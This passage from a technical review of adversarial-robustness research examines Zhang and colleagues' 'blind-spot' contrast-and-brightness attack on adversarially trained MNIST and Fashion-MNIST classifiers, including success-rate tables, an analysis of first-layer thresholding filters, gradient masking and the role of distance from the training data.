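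The main objection to the attack is that it falls outside the threat model stated for the defence. Carlini and colleagues, including Mądry, argue in their guide to evaluating defences that attacks should stay within that model. If a defence is claimed to resist changes up to a certain size, showing that it fails in some other way is "important and useful research" but "not a break of the defense". They recommend testing rotations, noise and common image corruptions on defences that are claimed to be robust in general, but they give adversarial training as an example of a defence for which no such claim is made.

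In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) refuted the robustness claims of thirteen published defences by defeating them under the threat models those claims covered. The blind-spot attack does not refute Mądry and colleagues' claim about MNIST, because it goes beyond the original threat model.

Zhang and colleagues reply that x′ counts as a natural image in its own right, so a robust classifier should resist small changes to it too. The definition in Carlini and colleagues' guide gives this some support. It describes the usual attacker as making small changes to inputs from the source of the data, and mentions the test set only as an example. If a greyer digit comes from that source, it should have its own box of allowed changes.

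The disagreement is therefore about what the source contains. On a narrow reading, the source is the process that produced MNIST, which gives digits a black background and would not produce a digit on a uniform background of 0.30. Zhang and colleagues read it more broadly, to include any image that people recognise as a digit and that the network classifies correctly. The broad reading is more relevant to anyone who wants to use the network, since an attacker who supplies the picture can also choose its background. But adversarial training can't be expected to cover pictures unlike any used in training.

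Even if the box is centred on the greyer digit x′, its half-width need not be 0.3. That limit suits digits at full contrast, and the equivalent at 70% contrast is 0.21. Zhang and colleagues' reply therefore gives a good reason to measure from x′, but it supports a threshold of 0.21 better than one of 0.3.

### Success at every threshold

The choice of threshold would matter less if researchers published results for all of them. This takes no extra computation with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which already returns a distance dᵢ for each picture i. If M is the number of pictures that the network classifies correctly before the attack, the success rate at threshold t is

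$$S(t)=\frac{\text{number of correctly classified pictures with } d_i<t}{M}$$

Sorting the distances and moving t up from zero gives the whole curve. An attack with a fixed limit, such as PGD, needs more work. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) run such an attack repeatedly on each picture, using a binary search to find the smallest limit at which it succeeds.

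Dong and colleagues used such curves to compare 16 networks and defences under 15 attacks, and also found that the choice of limit can change which defence looks more robust. Carlini and colleagues also recommend publishing the curve, partly because it can reveal a faulty attack. The success rate should never fall as the limit grows, and it should eventually reach 100%, because an attacker with no limit can replace the picture with one from another category. For attacks that don't set a limit, they recommend reporting the average or median distance.

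Curves would be especially useful for the blind-spot attack. Write S for the curve on the original pictures and S′ for the curve on the transformed ones. For a contrast-invariant classifier, ignoring the extra room to darken the background, every distance shrinks by a factor of α, so

$$S'(t)=S(t/\alpha)$$

Using the scaled threshold tests this equation at one point, where S′(αε) should equal S(ε). The success rate at the full threshold, S′(ε), should instead be compared with S(ε/α). Zhang and colleagues report both S′(αε) and S′(ε) for each transformation, but only S(ε) for the original images. At α = 0.9, the 75.2% success rate at the full threshold should therefore be compared with the rate on unaltered digits at a threshold of 0.33, which they don't report.

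To count by total displacement, a researcher would have to keep each adversarial image, not just its distance from x′, and measure how far it is from the original image x. The count could still be too low, because the search looks for adversarial images close to x′ rather than close to x.

The curves are only as accurate as the distances used to plot them, and Zhang and colleagues' illustrations show that the search did not always find the closest adversarial example. For one piece of clothing, the search from the original picture found an adversarial example at a distance of 0.218. After a transformation with α = 0.9 and β = 0, it found one at a distance of 0.099 from the transformed picture. That transformation changes no pixel value by more than 0.05, so the second adversarial example is at most 0.149 from the original, closer than the one the first search found.

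The same arithmetic works for all six pictures that Zhang and colleagues show for the Mądry-type networks. The difference is small for the three digits, where searches from the originals found adversarial examples at distances of 0.327 to 0.342, although there were closer ones, within 0.320 to 0.329. It is large for the other two pieces of clothing, where the searches found adversarial examples at 0.363 and 0.409, although there were some within 0.147 and 0.143.

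The corrected distances are all still above ε, so none of these corrections turns a failure into a success. But they mean that part of the apparent drop in distance after the transformation comes from a poor search on the original picture. The public contest provides an independent check on the digit network's success rate at ε. It did not cover the clothing network, which Zhang and colleagues trained themselves, so the 6.4% success rate on unaltered clothing is less certain than the 9.7% on digits.

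## What the attack achieved on digits and clothing images

Zhang and colleagues attacked six networks, three for MNIST digits and three for Fashion-MNIST clothing. Two are Mądry-type networks, one the digit network from the public contest and the other a clothing network that the team trained to the same design. The other four come from two training methods that offer some mathematical guarantee, so the experiment also shows whether the weakness is limited to networks trained against PGD.

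### Two other ways to train a robust network

Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, replaced the attack in the training loop with a calculated upper limit on the worst-case loss, which training then lowers. To calculate this limit, they let each unit of the network take a slightly wider range of outputs than it can really produce. This turns the search for the worst case into a linear program, a type of problem with well-understood bounds. The same calculation produces certificates for individual pictures. Both of their networks in the experiment have ε = 0.1.

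Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, kept an attack in the loop but removed its fixed limit. Their attacker can move a picture any distance and pays a penalty for it:

$$\max_{z}\ \left\{ L(\theta, z, y) - \gamma\,\|z-x\|_2^2 \right\}$$

Here z is the attacked picture, γ sets the size of the penalty, and ‖z − x‖₂ is the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). If γ is large enough, the expression has a single peak, and gradient steps can find it. In the MNIST experiment, this was true for 98% of the training pictures. The resulting guarantee covers the average loss when the whole collection of pictures shifts a little, but doesn't certify any single picture.

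For these last two networks, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at a straight-line distance of 2. An attacker could reach that limit by turning four black pixels white or by changing each of the 784 pixels by about 0.07. For comparison, Sinha and colleagues report an average distance of 9.21 between an MNIST digit and a completely black image.

### The success rates

Each cell below gives the attack success rate as a percentage, first at the full threshold and then at the scaled threshold, which is stricter to account for the lower contrast. The two thresholds are the same for unaltered images. A dash means Zhang and colleagues did not test that setting.

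| α, β | Mądry-type, digits | Mądry-type, clothing | Wong and Kolter, digits | Wong and Kolter, clothing | Sinha and colleagues, digits | Sinha and colleagues, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full threshold | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 (straight-line) | 2 (straight-line) |
| Clean accuracy, all settings | 98.1–98.5% | 86.1–86.4% | 97.4–97.5% | 79.1–79.4% | 98.4–98.7% | 87.8–88.5% |
| 1.0, 0 | 9.7 | 6.4 | 2.15 | 6.85 | 12.2 | 31.4 |
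| 0.95, 0 | – | 11.25 / 9.05 | 5.55 / 4.35 | 15.45 / 9.3 | 27.05 / 22.95 | 46.3 / 41.1 |
| 0.95, 0.025 | – | 22.55 / 18.55 | 28.5 / 17.55 | 39.75 / 29.35 | 36.15 / 30.9 | 58.0 / 53.3 |
| 0.9, 0 | 75.2 / 15.2 | 25.7 / 19.15 | 30.1 / 15.4 | 34.25 / 24.65 | 45.25 / 31.55 | 61.2 / 51.8 |
| 0.9, 0.05 | 93.65 / 82.5 | 62.6 / 55.95 | 86.35 / 80.7 | 69.95 / 65.2 | 58.9 / 45.6 | 69.1 / 62.85 |
| 0.8, 0 | 94.85 / 52.3 | – | – | – | – | – |
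| 0.8, 0.1 | 99.55 / 95.45 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 0.7, 0 | 98.6 / 82.45 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 0.7, 0.15 | 99.95 / 99.95 | – | – | – | – | – |

The transformations alone barely lowered clean accuracy. The largest loss was 0.7 percentage points, for the clothing network trained by the method of Sinha and colleagues. Yet every transformation raised the attack's success rate against every network, under both thresholds.

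Robust accuracy, calculated here from the attack success rates, starts at 88.7% for the Mądry-type digit network. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, it falls to 6.3% at the full threshold and 17.2% at the scaled one. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, it falls to 0.05% at either threshold, so the network has effectively no robustness left on digits that it still classifies with 98.1% accuracy.

The other networks lose less robust accuracy, but their losses are still large. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, the harshest setting tested on all of them, the Mądry-type clothing network drops from 80.6% robust accuracy to 32.2% at the full threshold and 38.0% at the scaled one. Wong and Kolter's digit network drops from 95.4% to 13.3% and 18.8%, and Sinha and colleagues' digit network drops from 86.7% to 40.4% and 53.5%.

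### Which results depend on the counting rule

The choice of threshold matters most for the mildest transformation of the digits. With α = 0.9 and β = 0, the Mądry-type network has a robust accuracy of 24.4% at the full threshold and 83.4% at the scaled one. The first figure suggests that a 10% cut in contrast removes most of the network's robustness, while the second, which is fairer, suggests that it lowers robust accuracy by about five points.

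Similarly, at α = 0.95 and β = 0, the attack's success rates against the three networks with ε = 0.1 rise by only 2.2 to 2.7 points at the scaled threshold. These results give little support to the claim that a barely visible loss of contrast is enough to defeat an ℓ∞-trained network.

Stronger contrast cuts remain effective under the stricter, scaled threshold. On digits, the success rate at this threshold without an offset is 52.3% at α = 0.8 and 82.45% at α = 0.7. The settings with an offset hold up best. At α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, moving to the scaled threshold lowers the success rate by 4.75 to 13.3 points, depending on the network, but the rates for all six networks remain far above their starting points.

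### The offset does more than the scaling

On the Mądry-type digit network, lowering α from 1 to 0.9 raises the success rate at the scaled threshold from 9.7% to 15.2%. Adding an offset of 0.05 then raises it to 82.5%. Without an offset, α has to fall to 0.7 before the attack does equally well.

The other three ℓ∞ networks behave the same way. On Wong and Kolter's digit network, for example, the scaling adds 13 points and the offset another 65. On the two networks trained with straight-line distance, however, the scaling adds about 20 points and the offset only 11 to 14, even though the offset moves these pictures a long way by that measure. When α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, a digit with 600 black pixels moves by at least 0.1 × √600, or about 2.4, which exceeds the threshold of 2. With the same α and no offset, no picture can move further than 1.4.

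For the ℓ∞ networks, the highest value that an attacker can give a black pixel helps to explain these unequal effects. With ε = 0.3 and the scaled threshold, it is

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{2} + \beta + 0.3\alpha \;=\; 0.5 - 0.2\alpha + \beta$$

Lowering α from 1 to 0.9 raises this ceiling by only 0.02, because the darker limit on the attacker cancels most of the effect of the brighter background. An offset of 0.05 raises it by the full 0.05.

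The ceiling predicts the success rate well. Sorting all 13 results for the Mądry-type digit network by ceiling, with the two thresholds mixed together, also puts their success rates in order. The rate is 9.7% at a ceiling of 0.30, 15.2% at 0.32, 52.3% at 0.34, 75.2% at 0.35, 82.45% at 0.36 and above 93% from 0.40 onwards. At the full threshold, two quite different settings (α = 0.9 with an offset and α = 0.8 without one) share the ceiling of 0.40, and their success rates are 93.65% and 94.85%. Among the 27 results for the three networks with ε = 0.1, only one pair is out of order, by 0.6 points.

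This doesn't yet show that bright backgrounds are the problem. The ceiling is also the largest total displacement the attacker can make, so the same ordering could appear if the networks failed more often as the allowed displacement grew.

The white strokes help to separate the two explanations. In the setting with α = 0.9 and an offset, the attacker can darken them only to 0.73 under the scaled threshold, whereas an ordinary attack on the original digit could darken them to 0.70. In all the settings with an offset, the attacker can never make a pixel darker than the ordinary attack could, and can make it brighter only if it was originally below 0.7. Every new success must therefore use that extra brightening, except for any adversarial examples that the ordinary search missed. This suggests that the explanation lies in how the network treats dark pixels.

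### How far to trust the smaller differences

Zhang and colleagues don't state how many pictures they attacked, but it was probably 2,000 correctly classified pictures per setting, because all 58 success rates are whole multiples of 0.05%. If so, the success rate of 99.95% means that the attack failed on one digit out of 2,000.

With 2,000 pictures, chance would typically move a success rate near 10% by at most 1.3 points in either direction. The rise from 9.7% to 15.2% on digits is much larger than that, and even the rises of two or three points at α = 0.95 are larger than chance would usually produce.

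A more serious concern is that the attack may have searched poorly on the unaltered pictures. In Wong and Kolter's own tests, their digit network got 1.80% of digits wrong without an attack and 4.11% wrong under PGD, a success rate of about 2.4%. Zhang and colleagues' attack had a similar success rate of 2.15% on a network with slightly lower clean accuracy, so the digit baseline looks sound.

The baseline success rate on clothing images looks too low. Wong and Kolter reported errors of 21.73% on unaltered images and 31.63% under PGD, equivalent to a success rate of 12.6%. Zhang and colleagues found 6.85%, about half as much. The two networks differ (their clean accuracies are 78.3% and 79.1%), so some of the gap may be real. But the illustrations include clothing images for which the search missed much closer adversarial examples. If the true baseline is near 12.6%, the 9.3% at α = 0.95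 and β = 0 is not evidence of a rise.

The large effects don't have this problem. Wong and Kolter's certificates show that no attack could succeed on more than about 4.1% of the digits or 16.4% of the clothing images that their networks classified correctly. Unless the networks in the blind-spot experiment were much weaker, a better search on the unaltered pictures could not have come close to the 80.7% and 65.2% success rates that Zhang and colleagues measured at the scaled threshold with α = 0.9 and β = 0.05.

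### Stronger brightening defeats the networks without an attack

Clean accuracy in the blind-spot experiment stays stable only when the changes are mild. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) applied 15 kinds of distortion, including brightening and fog, to the MNIST test digits, with no adversarial step afterwards. They made each distortion strong enough that the digits would be somewhat harder for networks to classify, and checked by eye that people could still read them.

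An ordinary network kept 97.32% accuracy on the brightened digits, while the accuracy of a network trained against PGD fell from 98.40% to 44.64%. Two other adversarially trained networks scored 31.03% and 10.36%, which is no better than guessing among ten digits in the second case. Fog reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 91.68% and the PGD-trained network's to 65.21%. Over all 15 distortions, the three adversarially trained networks made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary one.

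*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports results on the same distorted digits for two networks, one from Mądry and colleagues and one from Wong and Kolter. Both classify at least 98% of clean digits correctly, but on brightened digits accuracy falls to 27% for the Mądry network and 11% for the Wong and Kolter network.

The brightening in these tests was probably stronger than any in the blind-spot experiment, where a Mądry-type network still classified 98.1% of digits correctly on a background of 0.30. Together, the results suggest that networks lose robustness before accuracy as the background brightens.

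Training against changes limited by straight-line distance again seems to help. In the same comparison, a network trained this way kept 72% accuracy on the brightened digits. This fits the smaller losses of Sinha and colleagues' digit network, although two networks trained by different methods are weak evidence for a general rule. Networks without adversarial training can also have this weakness. Mu and Gilmer tested a capsule network, an alternative design that was not adversarially trained, and it scored just 19.67% on brightened digits.

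### Replication and scope

These later tests support the general finding that brightness is a weak point, but they don't repeat the attack. Ding and colleagues didn't replicate it either, because they trained a new network on each altered version of the data. No one appears to have published a replication of the success rates with the same networks and settings.

The rules of the contest that Mądry and colleagues ran excluded most of what the blind-spot attack does, because they required every submitted pixel to stay within 0.3 of its value in the original test digit.

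Zhang and colleagues may never have released their code. A 2025 copy of Huan Zhang's publication list links to code for many papers but only to a PDF for this one. The main digit experiment should still be fairly easy to repeat, since the weights of the contest network are public and the transformation takes one line of code. The clothing results would be harder to reproduce exactly, because Zhang and colleagues trained the Mądry-type network themselves. They presumably also trained the network based on Sinha and colleagues' method, since the original image experiments with that method used only MNIST.

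The experiment is also narrow. All six networks use training methods published by 2018, and there is only one network for each combination of method and dataset. All the images are small and greyscale, with bright objects on black backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues chose the constants by hand and tried only six transformations on the contest network and four on each of the others. The success rates apply only to those settings, and a systematic search over contrast and brightness could find settings that fool the networks more often.

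## Why it works on digits: fixed brightness thresholds in the network

The digit network that Zhang and colleagues attacked is small enough that a person can inspect most of its weights. Mądry and colleagues did so, comparing it with an ordinarily trained network and with a second adversarially trained one that differed only in its random starting weights. In both adversarially trained networks, the first layer had become a set of fixed brightness cut-offs. These suit digits on a pure black background, and they explain much of why a greyer background weakens the network so badly.

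### Three filters out of 32

The first layer has 32 filters, each a 5 by 5 grid of weights that slides across the picture. At every position, the network multiplies each pixel under the grid by the matching weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces a negative total with zero.

Both robust networks used only 3 of the 32 filters, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. A filter like this can't compare neighbouring pixels, so it can't detect an edge. Its output depends on one pixel at a time:

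$$\mathrm{ReLU}(ax-b)=\max(ax-b,\ 0)$$

Here x is the pixel's value from 0 to 1, and a and b are constants fixed by training. The output stays at zero until x reaches the cut-off b/a, then rises in a straight line. A pixel darker than b/a − ε therefore gives zero both before and after any permitted change. (When a = 1, the condition becomes b − ε, which is how Mądry and colleagues state it.)

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give approximate constants for the network that Zhang and colleagues attacked. Its three filters are

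$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.6(x-0.3)),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(1.34(x-0.3)),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(0.86(x-0.7))$$

The cut-offs are ε and 1 − ε, so an ordinary attack can't push any pixel of a purely black and white digit across either of them. It can, however, raise a black pixel exactly to the lower cut-off, which leaves no margin for further brightening. The other 29 filters have very small weights, so they still pass a faint signal from dark pixels.

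The later layers had changed too. In the second layer, only the weights connected to the three working filters mattered. In the last layer, both robust networks had similar built-in biases toward some categories. Mądry and colleagues suggest that these biases make the networks less likely to choose categories that are easy to attack. They also tried building all these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled those networks on every test picture.

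Other researchers had more success with cut-offs alone. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, added a thresholding layer to an MNIST network and came close to the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1, with no other change to the network or its training. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that rounding every pixel to black or white makes MNIST networks about as robust as adversarial training does. It isn't clear why the hand-built networks did so much worse, although Schmidt and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by only a third of the usual limit.

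*Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) points out that rounding works because it returns most background pixels to 0, the value they had in training. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed an artificial task in which every pixel has one of two values. On this task, a classifier that adds up weighted pixels needs far more examples to become robust than to become accurate, while one that rounds the pixels first needs no extra examples.

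A cut-off in the middle of the brightness range would have left more room for error. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a toy MNIST classifier that thresholds its inputs and resists changes of up to about 0.5. Adversarial training at 0.3 does little to encourage that much robustness, because on a black and white digit any cut-off between 0.3 and 0.7 would blank out the attacked background and keep the attacked strokes. The trained network's cut-off ended up at the bottom of that range, where even a slightly brighter background uses up the margin.

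### One background pixel through the filter

The strongest of the three filters is ReLU(1.34(x − 0.3)). This table shows what it does to a background pixel in an unaltered digit and at the two background levels that result from α = 0.7. The attacker brightens the pixel as much as each threshold allows.

| Background pixel | Value before attack | Output before attack | Value and output, full threshold | Value and output, scaled threshold |
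|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 | 0 | 0.30, output 0 | 0.30, output 0 |
| α = 0.7, β = 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.45, output 0.20 | 0.36, output 0.08 |
| α = 0.7, β = 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60, output 0.40 | 0.51, output 0.28 |

A white stroke pixel gives an output of 0.94 before an attack and at least 0.54 after an ordinary attack. A background pixel at 0.60 therefore produces about three quarters of the output of a heavily attacked stroke pixel.

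The filter outputs zero for all three background pixels before the attack, so the transformation alone doesn't change the output here. It only moves the pixel closer to the cut-off. The attacker can then turn the filter on wherever a false stroke would be useful, choosing from several hundred background pixels in a digit image. During training, the later layers rarely received background signals through these filters, so they had little chance to learn to discount them.

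Real digits also have some grey pixels along the edges of the strokes. An ordinary attack can push these pixels across a threshold without the transformation, which may explain some of its successes on unaltered digits.

### Why clean accuracy survives

Zhang and colleagues gave the Mądry-type networks transformed pictures that all lie within ε of the originals, the range in which adversarial training had trained the networks to give the same answer. Even the best attack in the public contest left accuracy at 88.00%, so a uniform contrast change, chosen without reference to the network, should do much less harm.

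With α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, black rises only to the lower cut-off and white doesn't change. On a purely black and white digit, the three working filters therefore give exactly the same outputs for the transformed picture as for the original, and only the 29 faint filters can respond differently. The network's answer is very unlikely to change as a result, but the network has lost all its protection against a further change to the background.

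If this account is right, accuracy should drop even without an attack once the whole background rises above 0.30, because the filters then turn on everywhere. That fits the 44.64% accuracy that Mu and Gilmer measured for a PGD-trained network on brightened digits, assuming they brightened the background past 0.30.

For networks trained by Wong and Kolter's method, certificates can prove a minimum accuracy under these transformations. In Wong and Kolter's own tests, certificates proved a correct answer for at least 94.18% of digits and 65.47% of clothing pictures under every change of up to 0.1 per pixel. None of the transformations that Zhang and colleagues tried on this type of network changes a pixel by more than 0.1, so none can reduce the accuracy of Wong and Kolter's own networks below those figures. The accuracies that Zhang and colleagues measured on slightly different networks were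 well above both figures.

### Success rates and the brightest background pixel

If the lower cut-off is the weak point, the attack should succeed more often the further it can push a black pixel past 0.3. The success rates do rise with the brightest value an attacked background pixel can reach, which is the transformed black level plus the success threshold. The next table adds the filter output, which was calculated for this report from Tramèr and Boneh's constants. Neither their paper nor Zhang and colleagues' paper includes this calculation.

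| Brightest attacked background pixel | Output of the strongest filter | Attack success rate on digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 9.7% |
| 0.32 | 0.03 | 15.2% |
| 0.34 | 0.05 | 52.3% |
| 0.35 | 0.07 | 75.2% |
| 0.36 | 0.08 | 82.45% |
| 0.37 | 0.09 | 82.5% |
| 0.40 | 0.13 | 93.65% and 94.85% |
| 0.44 | 0.19 | 95.45% |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 98.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.27 | 99.55% |
| 0.51 | 0.28 | 99.95% |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 99.95% |

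Most of the increase comes between 0.32 and 0.36, where each background pixel can add only a weak signal. Weak signals could be enough because the attacker controls so many of these pixels at once.

In that range, though, the attacker can also darken the strokes further than an ordinary attack could. The settings between 0.32 and 0.36 have no offset, so they move white pixels towards grey as much as black ones. At 0.36, for example, the attacker can lower a white pixel to 0.64, below the upper cut-off of 0.7.

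Two pairs of settings help separate the effect of brightening the background from that of darkening the strokes. At a background limit of 0.40, the attacker can darken white pixels to 0.70 in one setting and 0.60 in the other, but the success rates differ by only 1.2 points. At background limits of 0.36 and 0.37, the attacker can darken white pixels to 0.64 and 0.73 respectively, and the success rates are practically equal. Being able to darken the strokes further seems to matter little once the attacker can brighten the background.

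The same calculation works for the three networks with ε = 0.1. "Certificate-trained" means trained with Wong and Kolter's method. All success rates are percentages.

| Brightest attacked background pixel | Mądry-type, clothing | Certificate-trained, digits | Certificate-trained, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 6.4 | 2.15 | 6.85 |
| 0.120 | 9.05 | 4.35 | 9.3 |
| 0.125 | 11.25 | 5.55 | 15.45 |
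| 0.140 | 19.15 | 15.4 | 24.65 |
| 0.145 | 18.55 | 17.55 | 29.35 |
| 0.150, with offset | 22.55 | 28.5 | 39.75 |
| 0.150, without offset | 25.7 | 30.1 | 34.25 |
| 0.190 | 55.95 | 80.7 | 65.2 |
| 0.200 | 62.6 | 86.35 | 69.95 |

Only one pair, on the Mądry-type clothing network, is out of order, and that could be chance. At 0.150, the attacker can darken white pixels to 0.85 without the offset but only to 0.90 with it. The extra room to darken again makes no consistent difference, and on one network the attack succeeds less often with the extra room.

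These rates climb more gradually than those for the Mądry-type digit network. When the background can exceed ε by 0.05, the attack succeeds on 23% to 40% of pictures, compared with 75.2% on that network. A hard cut-off at ε would produce the Mądry-type network's steeper rise, but the attacker there also has a much larger limit.

The calculation doesn't apply to the networks trained by Sinha and colleagues' method, because a straight-line limit sets no fixed ceiling for each pixel.

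### What the ordering can't settle

The brightest background value is also the largest total displacement, so any network whose robustness ends soon after its training limit could produce a similar ordering, even without thresholding filters.

Wong and Kolter's networks may be an example. For each test digit, they computed the largest change for which they could certify that the network's answer would stay the same. Ordinary training gave about 0.007 for correctly classified digits, while their method raised it to about 0.1, the value used in training. The true distance to the nearest wrong answer may be larger than the certified one, but training gives no benefit for exceeding 0.1. Many first-layer weights in their digit network are zero, including every weight in some filters. They attribute the zeros to a term in the training objective and don't describe the filters as thresholds.

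The comparisons at equal background limits suggest that dark pixels matter more than bright ones in all these networks. That could simply be because a digit image has far more dark pixels than bright ones, so the attacker has more of them to change, whatever the filters look like.

A better test would dim the strokes and leave the background black, which Zhang and colleagues didn't try. This means multiplying every pixel by α on the 0 to 1 scale, which requires a negative β in the original formula. With α = 0.8 and the scaled threshold of 0.24, the attacked background would reach only 0.24, below the cut-off. White pixels could fall to 0.56, a total displacement of 0.44. Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of 95.45% at the same total displacement when the background was brighter.

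The success rate on the dimmed digits should be much lower than that if the lower cut-off is the main cause, and about as high if any displacement well beyond 0.3 is enough. The test wouldn't be perfect, because the dimmed strokes could still cross the upper cut-off.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, found single-weight filters in an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ changes, but not in networks trained against changes limited by straight-line distance or by the sum of all pixel changes. This could explain why the brightness offset did less damage to the networks trained by Sinha and colleagues' method, which also uses straight-line distance. Zhang and colleagues don't describe the filters in those networks or in the Mądry-type clothing network.

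The threshold explanation is therefore strongest for the Mądry-type digit network, where the filters have known cut-offs and robustness collapses just above the lower one. For the other networks, the order of the success rates is consistent with thresholds but doesn't show that they exist.

### Misleading gradients

Thresholding filters also cause gradient masking. They pass back a zero gradient for pixels below the cut-off, so a gradient-based attack gets almost no information about which dark pixels to brighten.

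Tramèr and Boneh showed that a gradient-based attack can make a network look more robust than it is. They trained an MNIST network against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, then attacked it with ℓ2 changes of up to 2, enough to brighten 16 pixels by 0.5 each. The network kept 78.1% accuracy under PGD, which uses gradients, but only 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predictions. When they plotted the loss around individual digits, it stayed flat and then jumped abruptly.

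PGD is much better at finding ℓ∞ changes within 0.3. Against the same network, it reduced accuracy to 91.1%, while a gradient-free attack reduced it only to 98.5%. Tramèr and Boneh explain that changes of this size rarely turn a thresholding filter on or off. The loss is therefore nearly flat but smooth, so PGD can still follow its small gradient.

Maini and colleagues saw the same pattern. Their ℓ∞-trained network had 68.8% accuracy under straight-line PGD but only 18.2% under the Boundary Attack. The network they trained with a straight-line limit had no single-weight filters, and PGD was the stronger attack on it, with 69.2% accuracy under PGD and 81.4% under the Boundary Attack. However, among networks trained against several kinds of change at once, they found no consistent relation between the number of single-weight filters and how misleading the gradients were. Some networks with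 more of these filters resisted gradient-free attacks better than networks with fewer.

The same problem affects the blind-spot attack. The transformed background is at or below 0.30 in every MNIST setting, so a search that began exactly at the transformed picture would get almost no gradient from the background. The two starting points that Zhang and colleagues used are therefore especially important. One is a blank grey image with every pixel at 0.5, which turns on both filters with the lower cut-off everywhere. The other is the transformed picture with added noise, which turns them on in only some of the background. With a noise standard deviation of 0.2, about 7% of black pixels start above 0.3, compared with 23% when the background is 0.15 and half when it is 0.30.

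A brighter background may therefore make adversarial examples easier to find as well as more common. The contest results rule out a large error in the success rate on unaltered digits, but there is no similar check for the transformed digits. The 15.2% success rate at α = 0.9 and β = 0 is the most doubtful, because under the scaled threshold a black pixel can pass the cut-off by only 0.02. Zhang and colleagues did not run a gradient-free attack on the same digits, which might have found adversarial examples that this search missed.

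## Is distance from the training data the cause?

Thresholding filters explain the weakness of one digit network well, but Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in networks where nobody has described such filters. Their more general explanation is that the networks have blind spots, where valid pictures have too little training data nearby for adversarial training to protect them. On this view, a contrast change weakens a network's defense because it moves a picture away from the training data, and photographs are hard to defend because no practical training set has examples close to every valid photograph.

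### How little the training covers

Suppose a network gives the right answer everywhere within a distance r of each training picture. An attacker starts from a valid picture at distance δ from the nearest training picture and changes it by up to ε. The result is at most δ + ε from that training picture, so the network is guaranteed to resist the attack if δ + ε ≤ r. When training and attack use the same limit, r equals ε, so the guarantee holds only when δ is zero, that is, for the training pictures themselves.

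Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, calculated how much this leaves exposed. They treat the valid pictures as a surface ℳ with k dimensions, one for each independent way in which a valid picture can vary. The surface lies in the space of all possible images, which has d dimensions, one per pixel value. A robust classifier has to be right at every image within ε of the surface, while training covers only a ball of radius ε around each training picture. For straight-line distance, and provided ε is small compared with the bends in the surface, they prove that

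$$\frac{\text{volume covered}}{\text{volume to defend}}\;\le\; n\cdot\frac{V_d}{V_{d-k}}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^{k}}{\mathrm{vol}_k(\mathcal{M})}$$

Here n is the number of training pictures, vol_k(ℳ) is the size of the surface, and V_d and V_{d−k} are the volumes of balls of radius 1 in d and d − k dimensions. With k and n fixed, V_d becomes tiny compared with V_{d−k} as d grows, so the bound shrinks towards zero.

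Suppose the valid digits form a flat 10-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space of digits, and the training digits lie on an even grid just dense enough that the balls around them contain every valid digit. By the same formula, those balls contain at most about three billionths of the images that need defending. The fraction is so small because nearly every change is almost at right angles to the surface, with 774 directions leading off it and only 10 along it. If a valid digit is 0.5 from the nearest training digit and the attacker moves it by 1 at right angles to the surface, then by Pythagoras' theorem it ends up √(0.25 + 1), or about 1.12, from the training digit, which is outside the ball of radius 1.

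The calculation is sound, but as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, it implies a problem only if the network behaves arbitrarily outside the balls. They also prove that, in one simple setting, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training picture can be robust with exponentially fewer examples. A classifier's behavior between training pictures therefore depends on the method as well as the data.

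Trained networks clearly don't behave arbitrarily on images far from their training data. Ding and colleagues note that the largest pixel difference between two pictures is nearly always close to 1. Two boxes that extend 0.3 in every direction overlap only if no pixel differs by more than 0.6 between the pictures at their centers, so the box around a test digit almost never touches the box around any training digit. The contest network was therefore adversarially trained on practically none of the images that an attacker can reach from a test digit, but it still withstands the attack on about nine test digits in ten. The blind-spot explanation therefore requires a looser definition of closeness.

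### Distance in feature space

Zhang and colleagues compare pictures by their features, the numbers that a late layer of a network produces, because they consider straight-line distance between pixels a poor guide to similarity. Let h(x) be the features of picture x. For the grey pictures they come from the network's first fully connected layer, and for CIFAR-10 from its last pooling layer. The distance from a test picture to the training set is

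$$D(x)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left\lVert h(x)-h(x_i)\right\rVert_2$$

where x₁ to x₅ are the five training pictures with the closest features.

They grouped the test pictures by this distance and attacked the correctly classified ones in each group. The attacks' success rate tended to rise with distance on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and also on a set of German traffic signs, for which they trained a network of the CIFAR-10 design with ε = 8/255. The trend was much the same whether the features came from a normally trained network or an adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, it was also much the same whether they averaged over 10, 100 or 1,000 neighbours.

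Unusual pictures are therefore easier to attack, but a lack of similar training pictures may not be the reason. A 4 that looks a bit like a 9 will have features some way from those of typical 4s and typical 9s, and a small change will make the network classify it as a 9. Such digits would be distant and vulnerable even if the training set contained plenty of them. Comparing only pictures that the network classifies with equal confidence would help separate these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues don't do this.

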